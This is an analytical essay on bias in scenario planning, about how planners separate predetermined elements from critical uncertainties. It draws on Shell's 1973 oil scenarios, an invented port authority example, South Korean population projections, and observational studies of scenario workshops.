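# Bias in deciding which drivers of the future count as certain, in scenario planning and in scenarios of advanced AI

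## How scenario builders separate certain drivers from uncertain ones

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can forecast with confidence. A group writes several scenarios, each describing one way the future could unfold, and checks its plans against all of them. Most histories, including SRI's *Scenario planning*, begin with Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military. Large companies later adopted the method, and according to Roth et al. (2024) it has consistently ranked among the 25 most used management tools.

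Scenario builders have to decide which drivers to treat as certain. A driver is a force or factor, such as economic growth or the price of oil, that shapes the future under study. Builders write the drivers they consider settled into every scenario and let others vary from one scenario to the next. A driver whose causes have already happened is called a predetermined element, and one that is both important and unpredictable is called a critical uncertainty. People who write scenarios about advanced AI face the same choice, even if they never hold a workshop.

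Scenario builders use judgement to decide which drivers are certain, and they can be wrong in two ways. They may keep a driver the same in every scenario when it could well have gone differently (a wrongly fixed driver), or treat a driver as uncertain when its course was already settled (a wrongly varied driver).

### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

The distinction took shape at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell around 1970. According to McKiernan's *Prospective thinking scenario planning meets neuroscience* (2016), Ted Newland brought the idea of scenarios into the company. Pierre Wack, an economist at its French subsidiary, went on to lead the planning group that developed them, and described the work in two Harvard Business Review articles. Later writers quote the definition in the first article, *Scenarios* (1985).

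Since 1965 Shell had planned six years ahead with a system that assumed a familiar world with more of everything. A study of the year 2000 then led its planners to doubt that the oil business could keep expanding. In 1970 the French subsidiary tried scenarios as an alternative. It was plainly uncertain how much natural gas would come on the French market, and whether the government would open up an oil regime that favoured national companies. Combining two possibilities for each gave four scenarios. Wack thought the result close to useless, because combining obvious uncertainties led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". The one benefit was that, by studying how the uncertainties interacted, the planners found that some outcomes were inevitable and others impossible.

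His definition of predetermined elements covers events that have already occurred, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. He illustrated it with the Ganges. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper basin, something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days after that, and at Benares two days later still. Nobody needs a gift for prophecy to know this, only a report of the rain. (How strictly to read "almost certainly" is a harder matter, and the tests for it need a discussion of their own.)

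Shell's planners studied how much oil each producing country had and how much oil income it could usefully spend. They found that no country had both large reserves and a use for much more income. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but little use for more revenue, while Indonesia needed the money but lacked the oil. No government therefore had both the means and the motive to pump as much as the importing countries would soon want, and those countries' imports were about to rise much faster than before. By 1973 the planners regarded a disruption as predetermined, but they treated its timing, the size of the price rise and the players' reactions as uncertain.

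Scenario planning exists to deal with uncertainty, but Wack had a practical reason for also identifying what is predictable. Shell's managers took risks on exploratory drilling every week, guided by geological theory and past finds. The first scenarios presented uncertainties without comparable guidance, and the managers could do nothing with them. Knowing what must happen, and what cannot, gave them something to reason from. It also shortened the list of open questions, because some drivers that looked uncertain turned out not to be. According to a summary by Futurescreening (2015), Thomas Chermack and Laura Coons, who worked through Wack's private papers, similarly concluded that identifying the predetermined elements uncovers the true uncertainties. Wack thought there were seldom enough predetermined elements to support a single forecast, and he wanted the uncertainties examined just as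 closely.

This account is by the man who ran the exercise and was published twelve years after events had vindicated his work, so it is better evidence of how Shell sorted its drivers than of how well it sorted them. Even by his own account, the 1972 scenarios that included a supply crisis placed it in 1975, when the producers' price agreement was due for renegotiation, but it came in the autumn of 1973. No more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios in the months after seeing them.

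Former Shell planners carried the method into consultancy and the universities. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) credits Wack with creating the matrix approach, which crosses two uncertainties to get four scenarios, and reports that most practitioners do not know it is only one of more than two dozen techniques. The matrix thus became the default, although it had disappointed Wack in France. *Pre-determined Elements in the Business Environment* (Burt, 2006) says that the study of predetermined elements, which Wack called "fundamental to serious planning", received "scant attention".

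### From a question to four stories

The workshop method that grew out of Shell and its successors is called intuitive logics. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns divide it into eight stages in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, and other manuals differ mainly in the order. Real workshops may depart from these instructions.

A group first agrees on a question and a horizon year. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), recommends looking at least five years ahead and generally ten to twenty or more. Participants then write drivers on sticky notes, one per note, working through political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental headings so that they don't miss a whole field. The manual recommends including the direction of change, so "Sustained economic growth in China" is better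 than "The Economy". This makes the notes clearer, but it also means that each note states an outcome before anyone has discussed how certain that outcome is.

Next the group draws arrows between the notes from cause to effect and gathers linked drivers into clusters. In an example from Wright and colleagues, eight notes on topics including interest rates, land zoning and developers' interest in inner-city projects form one cluster, the level of growth in inner-city housing. The participants then describe two extreme but plausible outcomes for each cluster.

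Then comes the sorting, for which most groups use an impact-uncertainty grid, a chart that ranks drivers or clusters by importance and by unpredictability. Wulf, Brands and Meissner (2011), in *A scenario-based approach to strategic planning*, give the most exact version. Stakeholders rate every factor from one to ten for its potential impact and again for its uncertainty, and the team plots the two scores:

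- High impact and high uncertainty makes a factor a critical uncertainty, and a candidate for building the scenarios.
- High impact and low to medium uncertainty makes it a trend or predetermined element. Their example is the ageing of Germany's population.
- Low impact makes it a secondary element, whatever its uncertainty, and the team can largely ignore it.

Under this procedure, a driver classed as certain may be less certain than the label suggests, for two reasons. First, the settled region extends up to *medium* uncertainty, a much looser standard than Wack's rain that has already fallen. Second, a factor's position depends on the other ratings. If all the ratings fall between three and eight, Wulf and colleagues recommend cutting off the empty ends of the scale so that the points spread across the chart. They regard this as only a matter of display, but it puts a factor with an uncertainty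 rating of three at the far left edge, where a reader would expect factors that are certain.

The workshop script in GO-Science's *Driver Mapping* (2024) allows only 30 to 40 minutes for sorting all the driver notes. Participants then mark the most important ones with coloured dots.

The order of work also matters. In *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, Wright and Goodwin have the team identify predetermined elements and critical uncertainties before any clustering. The eight-stage version has no separate step for predetermined elements. The group places clusters on the grid, picks the two that combine the most impact with the most uncertainty, and treats whatever lies at the predictable end as certain by elimination, without having to give a reason.

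The two chosen clusters become the axes of a two-by-two matrix. GO-Science's *Scenarios* (2024) gives an example in which one axis runs from a short pandemic to a long one and the other from cross-border collaboration to nationalism and insularity. Each quadrant is the outline of one scenario. Small teams develop the four outlines by adding events, a chronology and an explanation of cause and effect, with the predetermined elements and the lesser uncertainties as background. Finally, the organisation judges how each of its possible strategies would perform in each scenario, and prefers one that works in all four.

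### A port authority looks fifteen years ahead

In an invented example, a port authority is deciding in 2026 whether to build a new container berth and a storage site for new ship fuels, with a planning horizon of 2041. The port handles one million of the region's three million containers a year, and its present quays can handle 1.1 million. A workshop identifies six drivers. Two of them, tighter emission rules and the switch away from oil, are cause and effect, so the group combines them into one cluster with a single pair of ratings.

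| Driver | Impact | Uncertainty | Place on the grid | In the four stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the crane operators reach pension age | 6 | 1 | Predetermined element | Same in all |
| Regional container trade grows 3% a year | 9 | 3 | Predetermined element | Same in all |
| A neighbouring port opens a deep-water terminal | 9 | 8 | Critical uncertainty | First axis: opens or does not |
| Emission rules for ships tighten | 7 | 9 | Critical uncertainty (fuel cluster) | Second axis, with the next driver |
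| Ships switch from oil to new fuels | 7 | 9 | Critical uncertainty (fuel cluster) | Second axis: fast or slow |
| Cruise ships call more often | 2 | 6 | Secondary element | Background, or left out |

The crane operators are a predetermined element in Wack's sense because they are already at work and their ages are on file. The trade figure is in the same region of the grid because trade has grown for as long as anyone in the room remembers, but nothing that has already happened guarantees fifteen more years of growth.

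If regional trade grows 3 percent a year, it reaches about 4.67 million containers in 2041. Suppose the port keeps its third of that trade if the neighbour does not build, and drops to a quarter if the neighbour builds. The authority can test its two projects against both cases.

| Story | Neighbour's terminal | New fuels | Containers through the port | Berth needed? | Fuel site needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
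| 1 | Opens | Fast | 1.17 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Opens | Slow | 1.17 million | Yes | No |
| 3 | Does not open | Fast | 1.56 million | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Does not open | Slow | 1.56 million | Yes | No |

The authority builds the berth because it is worth building in all four scenarios. The fuel site is worth building in two of them, so a careful authority would reserve the land and wait.

Yet the berth's perfect score comes from the 3 percent trade growth that the group wrote into every story before the test began. If trade stays flat, the port handles 750,000 containers with a competitor next door and one million without, and the existing quays can take either. Even at 2.5 percent growth, the stories with a competitor end at 1.09 million containers, just under what the quays can already handle. The authority hedged against the drivers it knew were uncertain but committed its money on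 the basis of one it did not question. A wrongly fixed driver is the same in all four stories, so the group never tests a plan in a world where that driver turns out differently. Wrongly varying a driver usually does less harm. It uses up one of the two axes and draws the group's attention to worlds that cannot happen.

No one wrote a note about a seventh driver, the state's funding for dredging the harbour channel, so all four stories assume the dredging will continue. The scenario builders thus treat it as certain without ever having judged it so. The profile *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001) recounts that Wack proposed asking what any finished set of scenarios leaves out. That question is about the only defence against such omissions, since the grid can rank only the notes that people have written.

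Shell took a precaution in case a driver it treated as certain turned out not to be. Once its planners had concluded that an oil disruption was predetermined, they also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, which they considered illusions, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. Wack explained that they used these to measure how much the company would regret preparing for a disruption that did not arrive. For the port, the equivalent would be a fifth scenario with flat trade, which the eight standard stages do not call for.

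The missing fifth story matters more if people sort drivers badly, and psychology gives some reason to think they do. A note to *Scenario Planning*, an article by the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives three biases as theoretical reasons to expect people to underpredict change. The same biases may affect how people sort drivers, though the note doesn't show that they do. Availability, the tendency to judge something more likely or important because examples come easily to mind, would lead a group to list drivers that have been in the news and miss less prominent ones. Anchoring, which means starting from a given value and adjusting too little, would lead a group that begins at 3 percent growth to consider 2.8 and 3.2 and feel that it had covered the range. Overconfidence, or being surer than one's record warrants, would lead people to classify too many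 drivers as certain and so include them in every story.

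## What makes a driver predetermined

Wack's definition of a predetermined element includes events that have not happened yet but "almost certainly" will. If that phrase covers anything a group feels very sure of, such as the port's 3 percent growth in trade, a predetermined element is just a confident forecast, and an overconfident group could fill its scenarios with such forecasts.

The management scholar George Burt tightened the idea in 2006. Burt quotes the definition without "almost certainly" and adds that underlying systemic structures create the predetermined elements. A structure here is whatever carries a cause through to its effect. For the Ganges, the structure is the river basin, and the same rain falling on the far side of the watershed would never reach Benares. Burt developed the idea through one scenario project, which can illustrate how to look for structures but can't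 show how often people find the right ones.

Shell's oil study is a fuller example. As Wack tells it, American natural gas production levelled off in 1972 because regulators held its price down, and too few nuclear plants were running to fill the gap. Imported oil therefore had to supply most of the growth in American energy use. Japan's economy was growing by 11 or 12 percent a year, and its oil demand by about 20 percent. Iran would soon be pumping oil faster than companies were finding it, so it would gain more from raising prices than from raising output. Each fact alone looked like a trend or a policy, but together they meant that the importing countries were heading for a shortage.

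The last link in that chain was a choice by governments, and Wack included it anyway. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," he wrote. He evidently took "almost certainly" to cover a decision that anyone in the same position would make, which is a looser standard than the one set by the example of rain that has already fallen.

People may see the facts without grasping what follows from them. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art of re-perceiving*, reports that scenario groups had seen certain historical events but understood their significance only after discussing them together.

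### Where planners look, and what they mistake for certainty

Peter Schwartz, who later ran scenario planning at Shell, suggested four places to look for predetermined elements in his book *The Art of the Long View* (1991):

- Slow-changing phenomena, such as populations and infrastructure. The example in Japan in Canada's *The Art of the Long View by Peter Schwartz*, a reader's review, is the number of people who will reach a certain age by a certain date.
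- Constrained situations, in which a country or company has very little room to choose.
- Developments in the pipeline, which are under way but have not yet produced their results.
- Inevitable collisions, in which people hold to two courses that cannot both continue.

McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* gives a partly overlapping list: demographic trends, economic reactions to price changes, the reversal of unsustainable trends, and scheduled events. Both lists are useful for finding candidates, but a driver that fits one may still be uncertain. A slow-moving driver may change direction within the scenario's time horizon, and people can avoid a collision by giving up one of the two conflicting courses.

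Four other things are easy to confuse with a predetermined element, because a scenario builder may have good reason to hold each of them constant.

| What the builder holds constant | Example at the port | Why it is not predetermined |
|---|---|---|
| A trend | Regional trade has grown for decades | Past growth does not by itself cause future growth |
| A likely forecast | Economists give a 90 percent chance of growth next year | One such forecast in ten should fail |
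| A modelling constant | The port keeps a third of regional trade if its neighbour does not build | The builder chose the figure to make the sums possible |
| A choice someone could reverse | The state pays to dredge the channel | A new government could stop paying |

McKinsey suggests testing a trend by projecting it at least 25 years ahead and asking how long it can last. If container traffic in the port's region grew 3 percent a year, it would more than double in 25 years, and the planners would have to explain where the extra containers would come from.

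People disagree most about whether reversible choices count as predetermined. Serious Insights, a consultant's blog, lists already ratified regulation as a predetermined force, next to ageing populations. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Assess What Is Certain in a Sea of Unknowns* (2025) argues that a new regime can overturn a regulatory timetable but not the passing of generations, and this seems right. A law may be a safe assumption for two years but a poor one for twenty. The same caution applies to the choices of AI laboratories, which can change their plans much faster than a legislature.

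Scheduled events have this weakness too. All four of Shell's exploratory scenarios from 1971 assumed that oil-producing governments would raise their take at the renegotiation due in 1975. A signed agreement set that date, but it held only as long as the producers wanted it to, and they raised their take before 1975.

The MIT Sloan Management Review article also recommends reading through a finished set of scenarios and treating whatever stays the same in all of them as a stable reference point. This is risky, because a factor that stays the same shows what the writers assumed, and they still need a separate reason to believe it. The dredging money, for example, stays the same in all four of the port's stories because nobody thought of it.

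### An event can be certain when its consequences are not

Half the port's crane operators will reach pension age by 2041, barring deaths and departures. They may not retire then, because the government could raise the pension age or the port could pay people to stay. The port wants to know whether it will be short of crane operators, and that also depends on how many it trains and how many cranes still need someone in the cab.

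Students learning the method tend to confuse events with their consequences, and the grid can add to the confusion. In *Teaching scenario planning*, Wright, Cairns and Goodwin tell participants to rank how predictable an event's outcome is, not how predictable it is that the event will happen. An election with a fixed date therefore counts as unpredictable. By that rule Shell's oil disruption would also count as uncertain, since the planners did not know its size or how the players would react. Yet Wack included it in every scenario he took seriously. Both treatments make sense if the scenario builder separates the event from its consequences, includes the event in every scenario and lets the consequences differ.

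McKinsey's example of a scheduled event is the rate reset on American mortgages sold in 2005 and 2006 with low rates for the first three years. Anyone could work out from the contracts that many of these resets would come around 2008. The contracts did not guarantee McKinsey's conclusion that something bad was going to happen to the economy that year. The damage depended on where interest rates stood by then, whether borrowers could refinance and how exposed the banks were.

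Some outcomes are also certain to happen, but at an unknown time. McKinsey says that financial services cannot grow forever as a share of the economy, but admits that nobody knows at what percentage the growth will stop. A planner with a ten-year horizon cannot treat the end of that growth as predetermined, because it may come in year thirty.

### The argument for fixing a driver

The case for writing a driver into every scenario rests on three premises:

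1. The cause has already happened.
2. A known mechanism leads from the cause to the effect.
3. Nothing can interrupt that mechanism before the horizon year.

If all three premises are true, the effect will occur in every future that can still happen, so it belongs in every scenario. The reasoning is valid, which means any dispute must be about whether the premises are true.

The claim that the cause has already happened fails if the event is still to come, or if the scenario builder has misread it. Wack thought errors in studies of the future usually came from poor observation rather than poor reasoning. Poor observation can easily happen in workshops. Wright and colleagues describe participants who treat whatever they find on the internet as knowledge, without asking what interest the source has or looking for a second one.

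A scenario builder does not know the mechanism behind a driver if they have only a pattern or the wrong theory. McKinsey treats the reaction to a price rise as predetermined, because higher prices drive up supply. Wack's planners held that oil would do the opposite for a number of years, because the main exporters would want to produce less as the price rose. Both accounts appeal to economic self-interest, and a group that had read only one of them could easily write the wrong reaction into every scenario. Diagramming causes in a workshop does not settle which reaction to expect. Wright and colleagues regard the causal links in such diagrams as the group's own constructions, not objective truth.

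The hardest claim to support is that nothing can interrupt the mechanism, because it must hold against every possible event. Wack supported it by naming possible interruptions. He listed two developments that could delay the oil disruption, and ruled out both. Reserves as large as the Middle East's might be found in a region that could readily spend the revenue, or the consuming countries might seize the producers. An earlier Shell study had named a third, something close to a lasting worldwide depression, which would have held down demand. The planners later dismissed it because economies were booming and they expected governments to pursue growth whatever happened. Other people can check a list like this, unlike a feeling of certainty, but it contains only the interruptions that somebody thought of.

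A longer horizon weakens this premise. Wack's floodwater takes about a week to reach Benares, which is too little time to build a dam. Over decades people can build one, and India has since built a large dam at Tehri, upstream of Rishikesh. If something has a 2 percent chance each year of interrupting a mechanism, the chance of an interruption is about 6 percent over three years and about 26 percent over the port's fifteen years.

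Doubts also add up across the premises, even when each one seems safe. A group that is 90 percent sure of the cause, 90 percent sure of the mechanism if the cause is real, and 90 percent sure of no interruption if both hold should be only about 73 percent sure of the effect (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Few people would call that "almost certainly".

These premises give a workable reading of Wack's phrase. An event that has not yet occurred can count as predetermined if the scenario builder can point to causes that have occurred, explain how they lead to the event, and name what would have to happen to stop it. The oil disruption meets these conditions, with some doubt about the governments. The port's trade growth does not, because the group has given neither a cause nor a mechanism.

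### People already born, and births still to come

Almost every guide uses population as its example of a predetermined element. McKinsey writes that "Demography is destiny" and sees uncertainty, such as how much longer people will live, only "at the margin".

The argument works well for people who are already alive. The cause is their birth, which has happened. The mechanism is ageing, which only death or migration can interrupt. The horizon determines how much of the population is settled. If it is fifteen years away, nearly everyone who will be over fifteen has already been born, so the port can count its future adult workforce with some confidence, apart from migration. A school authority planning for the same year cannot count its youngest pupils, because they haven't been born yet. Future births fail the first test because their cause lies in decisions that people haven't made.

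South Korea shows how large the difference can be. In December 2016 its national statistics office projected that the population would grow until 2031 and peak at 52.96 million. In 2015 the fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current rates, had been 1.24, and the projection assumed a slow recovery. Instead the rate fell to 0.72 in 2023. Annual births dropped from about 438,000 to 230,000 over those eight years. When the office published new projections in December 2021, it put the peak at 51.84 million, in 2020, eleven years earlier than it had expected. (The pandemic also reduced immigration, so fertility does not explain all of the shift.)

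The 2016 projection was much more accurate for old people. It projected that the population aged 65 and over would pass ten million in 2025, and the number of registered residents of that age reached ten million in July 2024. All of them were born before 1960. A scenario builder who treated "demographic change" as a single driver would have combined one of the safest drivers with one whose projection was badly wrong within a few years.

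### What each error costs

When a planner wrongly treats a driver as certain, nobody watches for signs that it is changing, and the loss depends on how long the planner's commitments last. For this reason, Shell set the delays in its phantom scenarios at five years, the typical time to bring a new oil facility into service, and fifteen years, the typical time to pay it off.

Treating a predetermined driver as uncertain wastes effort. Serious Insights warns that putting predetermined trends on the axes of a matrix produces "four flavors of the same future", though the result is slightly different when only one axis is predetermined. If the neighbouring port has already half built its terminal and is sure to finish it, two of the port authority's four scenarios cannot happen, and the other two differ only in how fast ships change fuel.

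This error becomes serious when preparation takes a long time. Shell's planners calculated that even a wartime crash programme could not deliver alternative fuels before the 1980s. A government that treated the oil disruption as just one possibility and waited would have lost years of preparation that it could not make up later.

In an example from MIT Sloan Management Review, an electricity company may build too little if it assumes that more efficient chips will hold down AI's demand for power, or too much if it assumes that the demand is nearly insatiable. Treating future demand as uncertain protects the company from both mistakes, but it causes some delay and requires a more flexible, probably more expensive plan.

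A rough rule for borderline drivers is that an extra scenario is worth writing when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the driver turns out otherwise, *L* is the loss a planner could avoid by preparing for that, and *C* is the cost of writing the scenario. If the port's berth would be a 200 million euro mistake under flat trade, and a fifth scenario costs 50,000 euros of staff time, the scenario is worth writing at any probability above 1 in 4,000. Giving the driver an axis of the matrix is a much harder decision, because it displaces another uncertainty.

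### The objection to sorting at all

The mainstream scenario method, which grew out of Shell, sorts factors into constant, predetermined and uncertain ones. Postma and Liebl (2005) argue in *How to improve scenario analysis as a strategic management tool?* that it handles trends badly when they occur alongside their own countertrends or when nobody thought of them beforehand. They suspect this is partly because the method requires every scenario to be consistent and to follow a chain of causes.

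Container trade could easily behave this way. Shipping lines may order larger vessels for long routes while manufacturers move factories closer to their customers, and both trends can continue for years. The group has to give a note about trade a single position on the grid. If the group calls trade predetermined, the countertrend disappears. If it calls trade uncertain, long-distance trade grows in two stories and shrinks in the other two, and no story contains both trends. Postma and Liebl want scenarios that include such paradoxical trends, and they want some scenarios to be deliberately inconsistent. Derbyshire and Wright (2014), in *Preparing for the future*, similarly argue that the emphasis on causes limits intuitive logics, and they propose a complementary method that leaves causation out.

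Workshop participants don't have to label each factor as uncertain or predetermined when they write it down. O'Brien, who also taught the method, had required this by asking students for at least 40 uncertain factors and a smaller number of predetermined ones. Wright and colleagues drop that step and treat certainty as relative, something that emerges as people compare the issues with each other. In their example, six students listed 81 factors about health and education in sub-Saharan Africa, moved them around a wall for about an hour and ended with eight clusters. They discarded none of the factors and had to include each one in one of the final stories, and anyone could add new factors at any stage.

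This answers part of the objection, because a trend and its countertrend can sit in the same cluster and a late idea can still be added. But if the group chooses a cluster as an axis, it gives that cluster two outcomes, which tends to separate the trend and countertrend again. Ideas that nobody thinks of at any stage are also still missing.

The three premises also provide a defence against Postma and Liebl's first complaint. A countertrend is a possible interruption, so a scenario builder who checks for interruptions should find it and refuse to call the trend predetermined. The complaint therefore applies more to the loose category, in which strong trends count as settled, than to Wack's rain example. Their complaint about unforeseen trends applies to both, because no list of possible interruptions is ever complete.

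Ranking eight clusters by relative certainty shows which is the most predictable, but even that one can still be very hard to predict. To judge how predictable it is, a group needs some standard outside the ranking. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, propose a measure of uncertainty for scenario planning that does not rely on probabilities. The three premises are a cruder standard, but a group can apply them in a few minutes to each driver it plans to include in every story.

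## What researchers saw when they watched scenario builders at work

A few researchers have watched groups discuss which drivers to treat as settled. Manuals don't show whether groups actually test those drivers, and finished scenarios rarely do, because their writers seldom record the discussions behind them. The researchers' evidence comes from outside AI.

### Hidden cameras in a business school

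The most detailed record of a workshop comes from Bradfield's (2012) doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, *Scenario success criteria*. The workshop was part of an optional MBA course designed and taught by Kees van der Heijden, who had headed group planning at Shell and worked with Wack. Students worked in groups of five or six. Each group wrote scenarios for one member's company, and that member played a senior manager there. Including lectures and breaks, the full-time students had about 36 scheduled hours over several weeks, and the part-time students had about 29 hours in one long weekend.

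Bradfield worried that students would behave differently if they knew someone was watching. He hid a small camera in the ceiling of one room, disguised as part of the sprinkler system, and filmed another room through a one-way mirror. When the course ended, he told the students and asked for their consent. They all gave it, one only after receiving copies of the recordings. After a pilot, he studied three groups in detail. He transcribed the tapes himself, labelled each remark, and grouped the labels into broader patterns. The students speculate about what might change "before the turn of the century", so the filming dates from the 1990s, long before he finished the thesis.

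Van der Heijden wanted the groups to consider as many drivers as possible. The groups mostly raised subjects that were in the news, such as AIDS, China's rise, the European Union, the British economy and technology. Someone would mention famine, religion or natural resources, and the group would move on. Between sessions the students were meant to fill gaps in their knowledge, but many instead looked up the client company and its competitors, or found more articles on topics they had already discussed.

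The next written instruction was to separate the predetermined elements from the uncertainties, and van der Heijden explained in a lecture why this mattered. None of the three student groups treated it as a task. Nobody asked whether a driver was predetermined, how the group knew, or whether anyone should check. Adding such a step to versions of the method that lack one may therefore not be enough.

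Bradfield presumes that the students thought it unnecessary because they already had clear ideas about which drivers were settled and where they were heading. Some of their remarks fit this explanation. One student listed "things that are kind of given", including demographic change, rapid technological change and more fragmented markets. Another expected ten more years of the slow decline that Britain had supposedly seen for forty, and called this "quite predictable if you think about it". The British economy went on to grow by close to 3 percent a year until 2008. When a student suggested that technology was predictable, another agreed without much conviction. Someone then pointed out that you read about technology everywhere, and asked whether that made it predictable. Frequent news coverage doesn't make a driver's course predictable.

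### The axes the students chose

When they reached the grid, the groups argued at length about what "predictable" meant. Some thought it referred to an event and others to the event's outcome. Teachers of the method describe the same confusion. One student in the part-time group distinguished the two, saying that regulation was predictable but its consequences were not.

The final choice of axes could be much quicker. One full-time group went back and forth over the European Union, technology, competition and the economy. Then a member pointed out that they were running out of time and suggested the economy and competition, and the others agreed. The part-time group settled on political change and customer behaviour, and one member remarked that this was where they had started.

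Bradfield lists ten pairs of axes from the course, including some from groups he did not film.

| One axis | Other axis |
|---|---|
| Economy, high or low | Competition, high or low |
| Economic climate, good or poor | Competition, open or restricted |
| Global economy and trade, expanding or contracting | Political situation, stable or uncertain |
| Global economy, fast or moderate growth | Market trends, favourable or unfavourable |
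| Regional economy, good or bad | Social investment, rising or falling |
| Technology growth, fast or slow | Public funding of research, high or low |
| Technology spending, high or low | Industry culture, dynamic or static |
| Technology convergence, fast or slow | Politics, nationalism or free trade |
| Technology competence | Customer intimacy |
| Political intervention or free market | Public behaviour, passive or active |

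Every pair of axes includes the economy, technology or politics, much as O'Brien had found in a similar classroom exercise. Technology appears in four pairs, although two of the filmed groups had called it predictable. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, since the groups had different client companies and the four axes cover different aspects of technology. Still, whether students treated technology as settled depended partly on which group they were in, and no group had to defend its answer.

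Groups could choose a driver as a critical uncertainty, make it an axis, and still vary it little in their scenarios. One axis for the global economy ran from moderate to fast growth, which ruled out a contraction from the start. Other groups named wider extremes but wrote stories that stayed near the middle. Several used the economy as an axis, yet no scenario contained a serious economic crisis, and the "high" growth was modest too.

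The filmed groups did consider more extreme possibilities. In one group, a member thought Britain could plausibly be back in recession within a year. Another replied that this was "pushing the boat out too far", and the group settled on an economy that would grind along. Students also suggested that technological progress might stall, perhaps because the public came to distrust it, but the others quickly rejected the idea as implausible.

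Most groups of students wrote only three of their four scenarios, because they were short of time and one quadrant usually seemed illogical. One such quadrant combined weak economic growth with rising social investment. Dropping it means assuming that social investment must follow growth, although governments sometimes spend more in a downturn. The students treated both drivers as uncertain but the relationship between them as certain.

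### Haste, marks or bias

Each group stopped taking in new ideas somewhere past the middle of the available time. Bradfield calls this "congealing". When Van der Heijden visited the groups and suggested that some of their causal links might be accidental, the students nodded, then continued as before once he had left. He also told one group that the evidence showed technology moving more slowly than people believed, and this had no effect either. When Bradfield pointed out to another group that pneumonia, diarrhoeal diseases and malaria killed more children in developing countries than AIDS did, the students went on discussing AIDS.

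Bradfield blames the design of the course as well as the students' thinking. He recommends a facilitator who stays with the group throughout and can challenge its assumptions before they become fixed. The study cannot show that this would help, because none of the groups had such a facilitator, though the recommendation sounds sensible. The students were partly responsible for the shortage of time, because they spent longer on strategy for the client, a familiar subject, than on developing the scenarios.

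Bradfield suggests that the students may also have been cautious because they were being marked, and van der Heijden, who taught the course, might have found extreme scenarios implausible. Bradfield saw no direct evidence of this. If he is right, some students may have left out a recession that they privately thought quite possible. Working planners may hold back for a similar reason if they expect a client to laugh at an idea.

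Bradfield's own interpretation gives more weight to bias, including availability, anchoring and a tendency to look for confirming evidence. An appendix sorts extracts from the transcripts under these headings, and some fit better than others. Availability fits the students who argue for including China because they have just read an article or seen a documentary about it. Bradfield classes as anchoring a student's insistence that the rules on textile imports would change in 2005 and not before. That student was right about the date, which governments had agreed in advance, and the international quotas ended on 1 January 2005. (The European Union and China agreed new limits on some Chinese textiles that June, so the event was more certain than its consequences.) He also classes as anchoring a student's rejection of a strategy because the company's boss would never accept it, which could be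 a fixed idea or inside knowledge.

The recession also fits the bias explanation poorly. Britain had been through one in the early 1990s, so availability should have made another easy to imagine, but the group dismissed it because the news was now about growth. Including a recession could have been attributed to availability too, so the concept explains little here unless someone says beforehand which memories will count. The majority's forecast turned out well, because Britain had no further recession until 2008, but leaving a recession out was still poor scenario planning. The country had been through three in about twenty-five years, and a company planning five or ten years ahead had good reason to test its strategy against another.

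Bradfield had read the research on bias before he analysed the tapes, and he acknowledges that it shaped what he expected to find. Two senior colleagues checked samples of his coding and thought it appropriate, but nobody else coded the full set. He also missed conversations outside the filmed rooms, including some in the student lounge, so a group might have discussed its predetermined elements there. With only three groups and no comparison group, his study cannot show how common the omission is, or whether groups that do the step sort their drivers any better. It does show that written instructions and an expert teacher do not guarantee that a group will do the step.

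### Four years among Dutch futurists

Professional futurists have more time than students and are not graded. They also have more influence in the Netherlands, where government planning agencies regularly publish studies of the future that policymakers cite and newspapers sometimes put on the front page. *Dealing with prognostic uncertainty* (van Asselt, Mesman and van 't Klooster, 2007) reports on fieldwork among these futurists between 2001 and 2005. Van Asselt and van 't Klooster sat in on meetings, recorded many of them, collected documents and emails, and asked people what they were doing. They did this at the agencies for the environment and for spatial planning and at an energy research centre, and also observed the economic planning agency when it joined a shared project. Mesman had studied how doctors and nurses in newborn intensive care cope with an unknown outcome, and the team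 used those findings as a guide to what to look for.

The futurists talked about uncertainty all the time, and their reports admitted it. In practice, they had ways of treating a doubtful matter as settled and basing the rest of the study on it. One was to rely on a policy target. In a discussion of some poorly understood effects on health and ecosystems, a futurist called the size of the uncertainty alarming. A colleague answered that it was no worry, because Europe had set a norm, meaning an official limit or target. Accused of hiding behind the norm, the colleague agreed but said it was practical, and added that "we have got rid of that very large uncertainty".

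That remark may have been half a joke, but treating a driver as certain for that reason fails the test for a predetermined element. The norm has already been agreed, but governments may not enforce it, and the harm may turn out to be serious even below the limit. The port authority would make the same mistake if it assumed in every scenario that ships had halved their emissions because a treaty required it.

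The futurists also treated possible events as definite ones. In an environmental report that looked 30 years ahead, they argued that new technologies meant to solve environmental problems might create new ones. They then assumed this would happen and based an unconditional recommendation on it. Van Asselt and colleagues point out that once people treat some uncertainties as real risks, they start to see the others as harmless and dismiss them.

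People's attitudes to risk influenced which uncertainties they noticed. In a workshop, 18 futurists split into groups that each took on a different attitude: welcoming risk, accepting it under careful control, or avoiding risks to nature. Each group highlighted some uncertainties and neglected others. The futurists agreed that their usual work followed the careful-control approach. An analysis of the workshop found that this approach tends to neglect shocks and new kinds of risk, such as those from genetic modification. An agency's habits therefore affect which drivers get onto the grid, even when nobody is dishonest.

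### The past as a yardstick

Most of the futurists said they rejected forecasting from past trends. At one meeting about a project that looked some 40 years ahead, only one of the eight people present defended it openly, saying that historical trends should be "a yardstick" and that scenarios which broke with them were unrealistic. The others objected, and one asked why new circumstances should always fit current trends. Yet the objectors used the same standard. One said that a scenario became less realistic the further it moved from the average trend, and another defended a particular choice "because that is the trend". Van Asselt and colleagues found that ideas about sudden, radical change appealed to people early in a project but came to seem exotic or implausible as the work went on.

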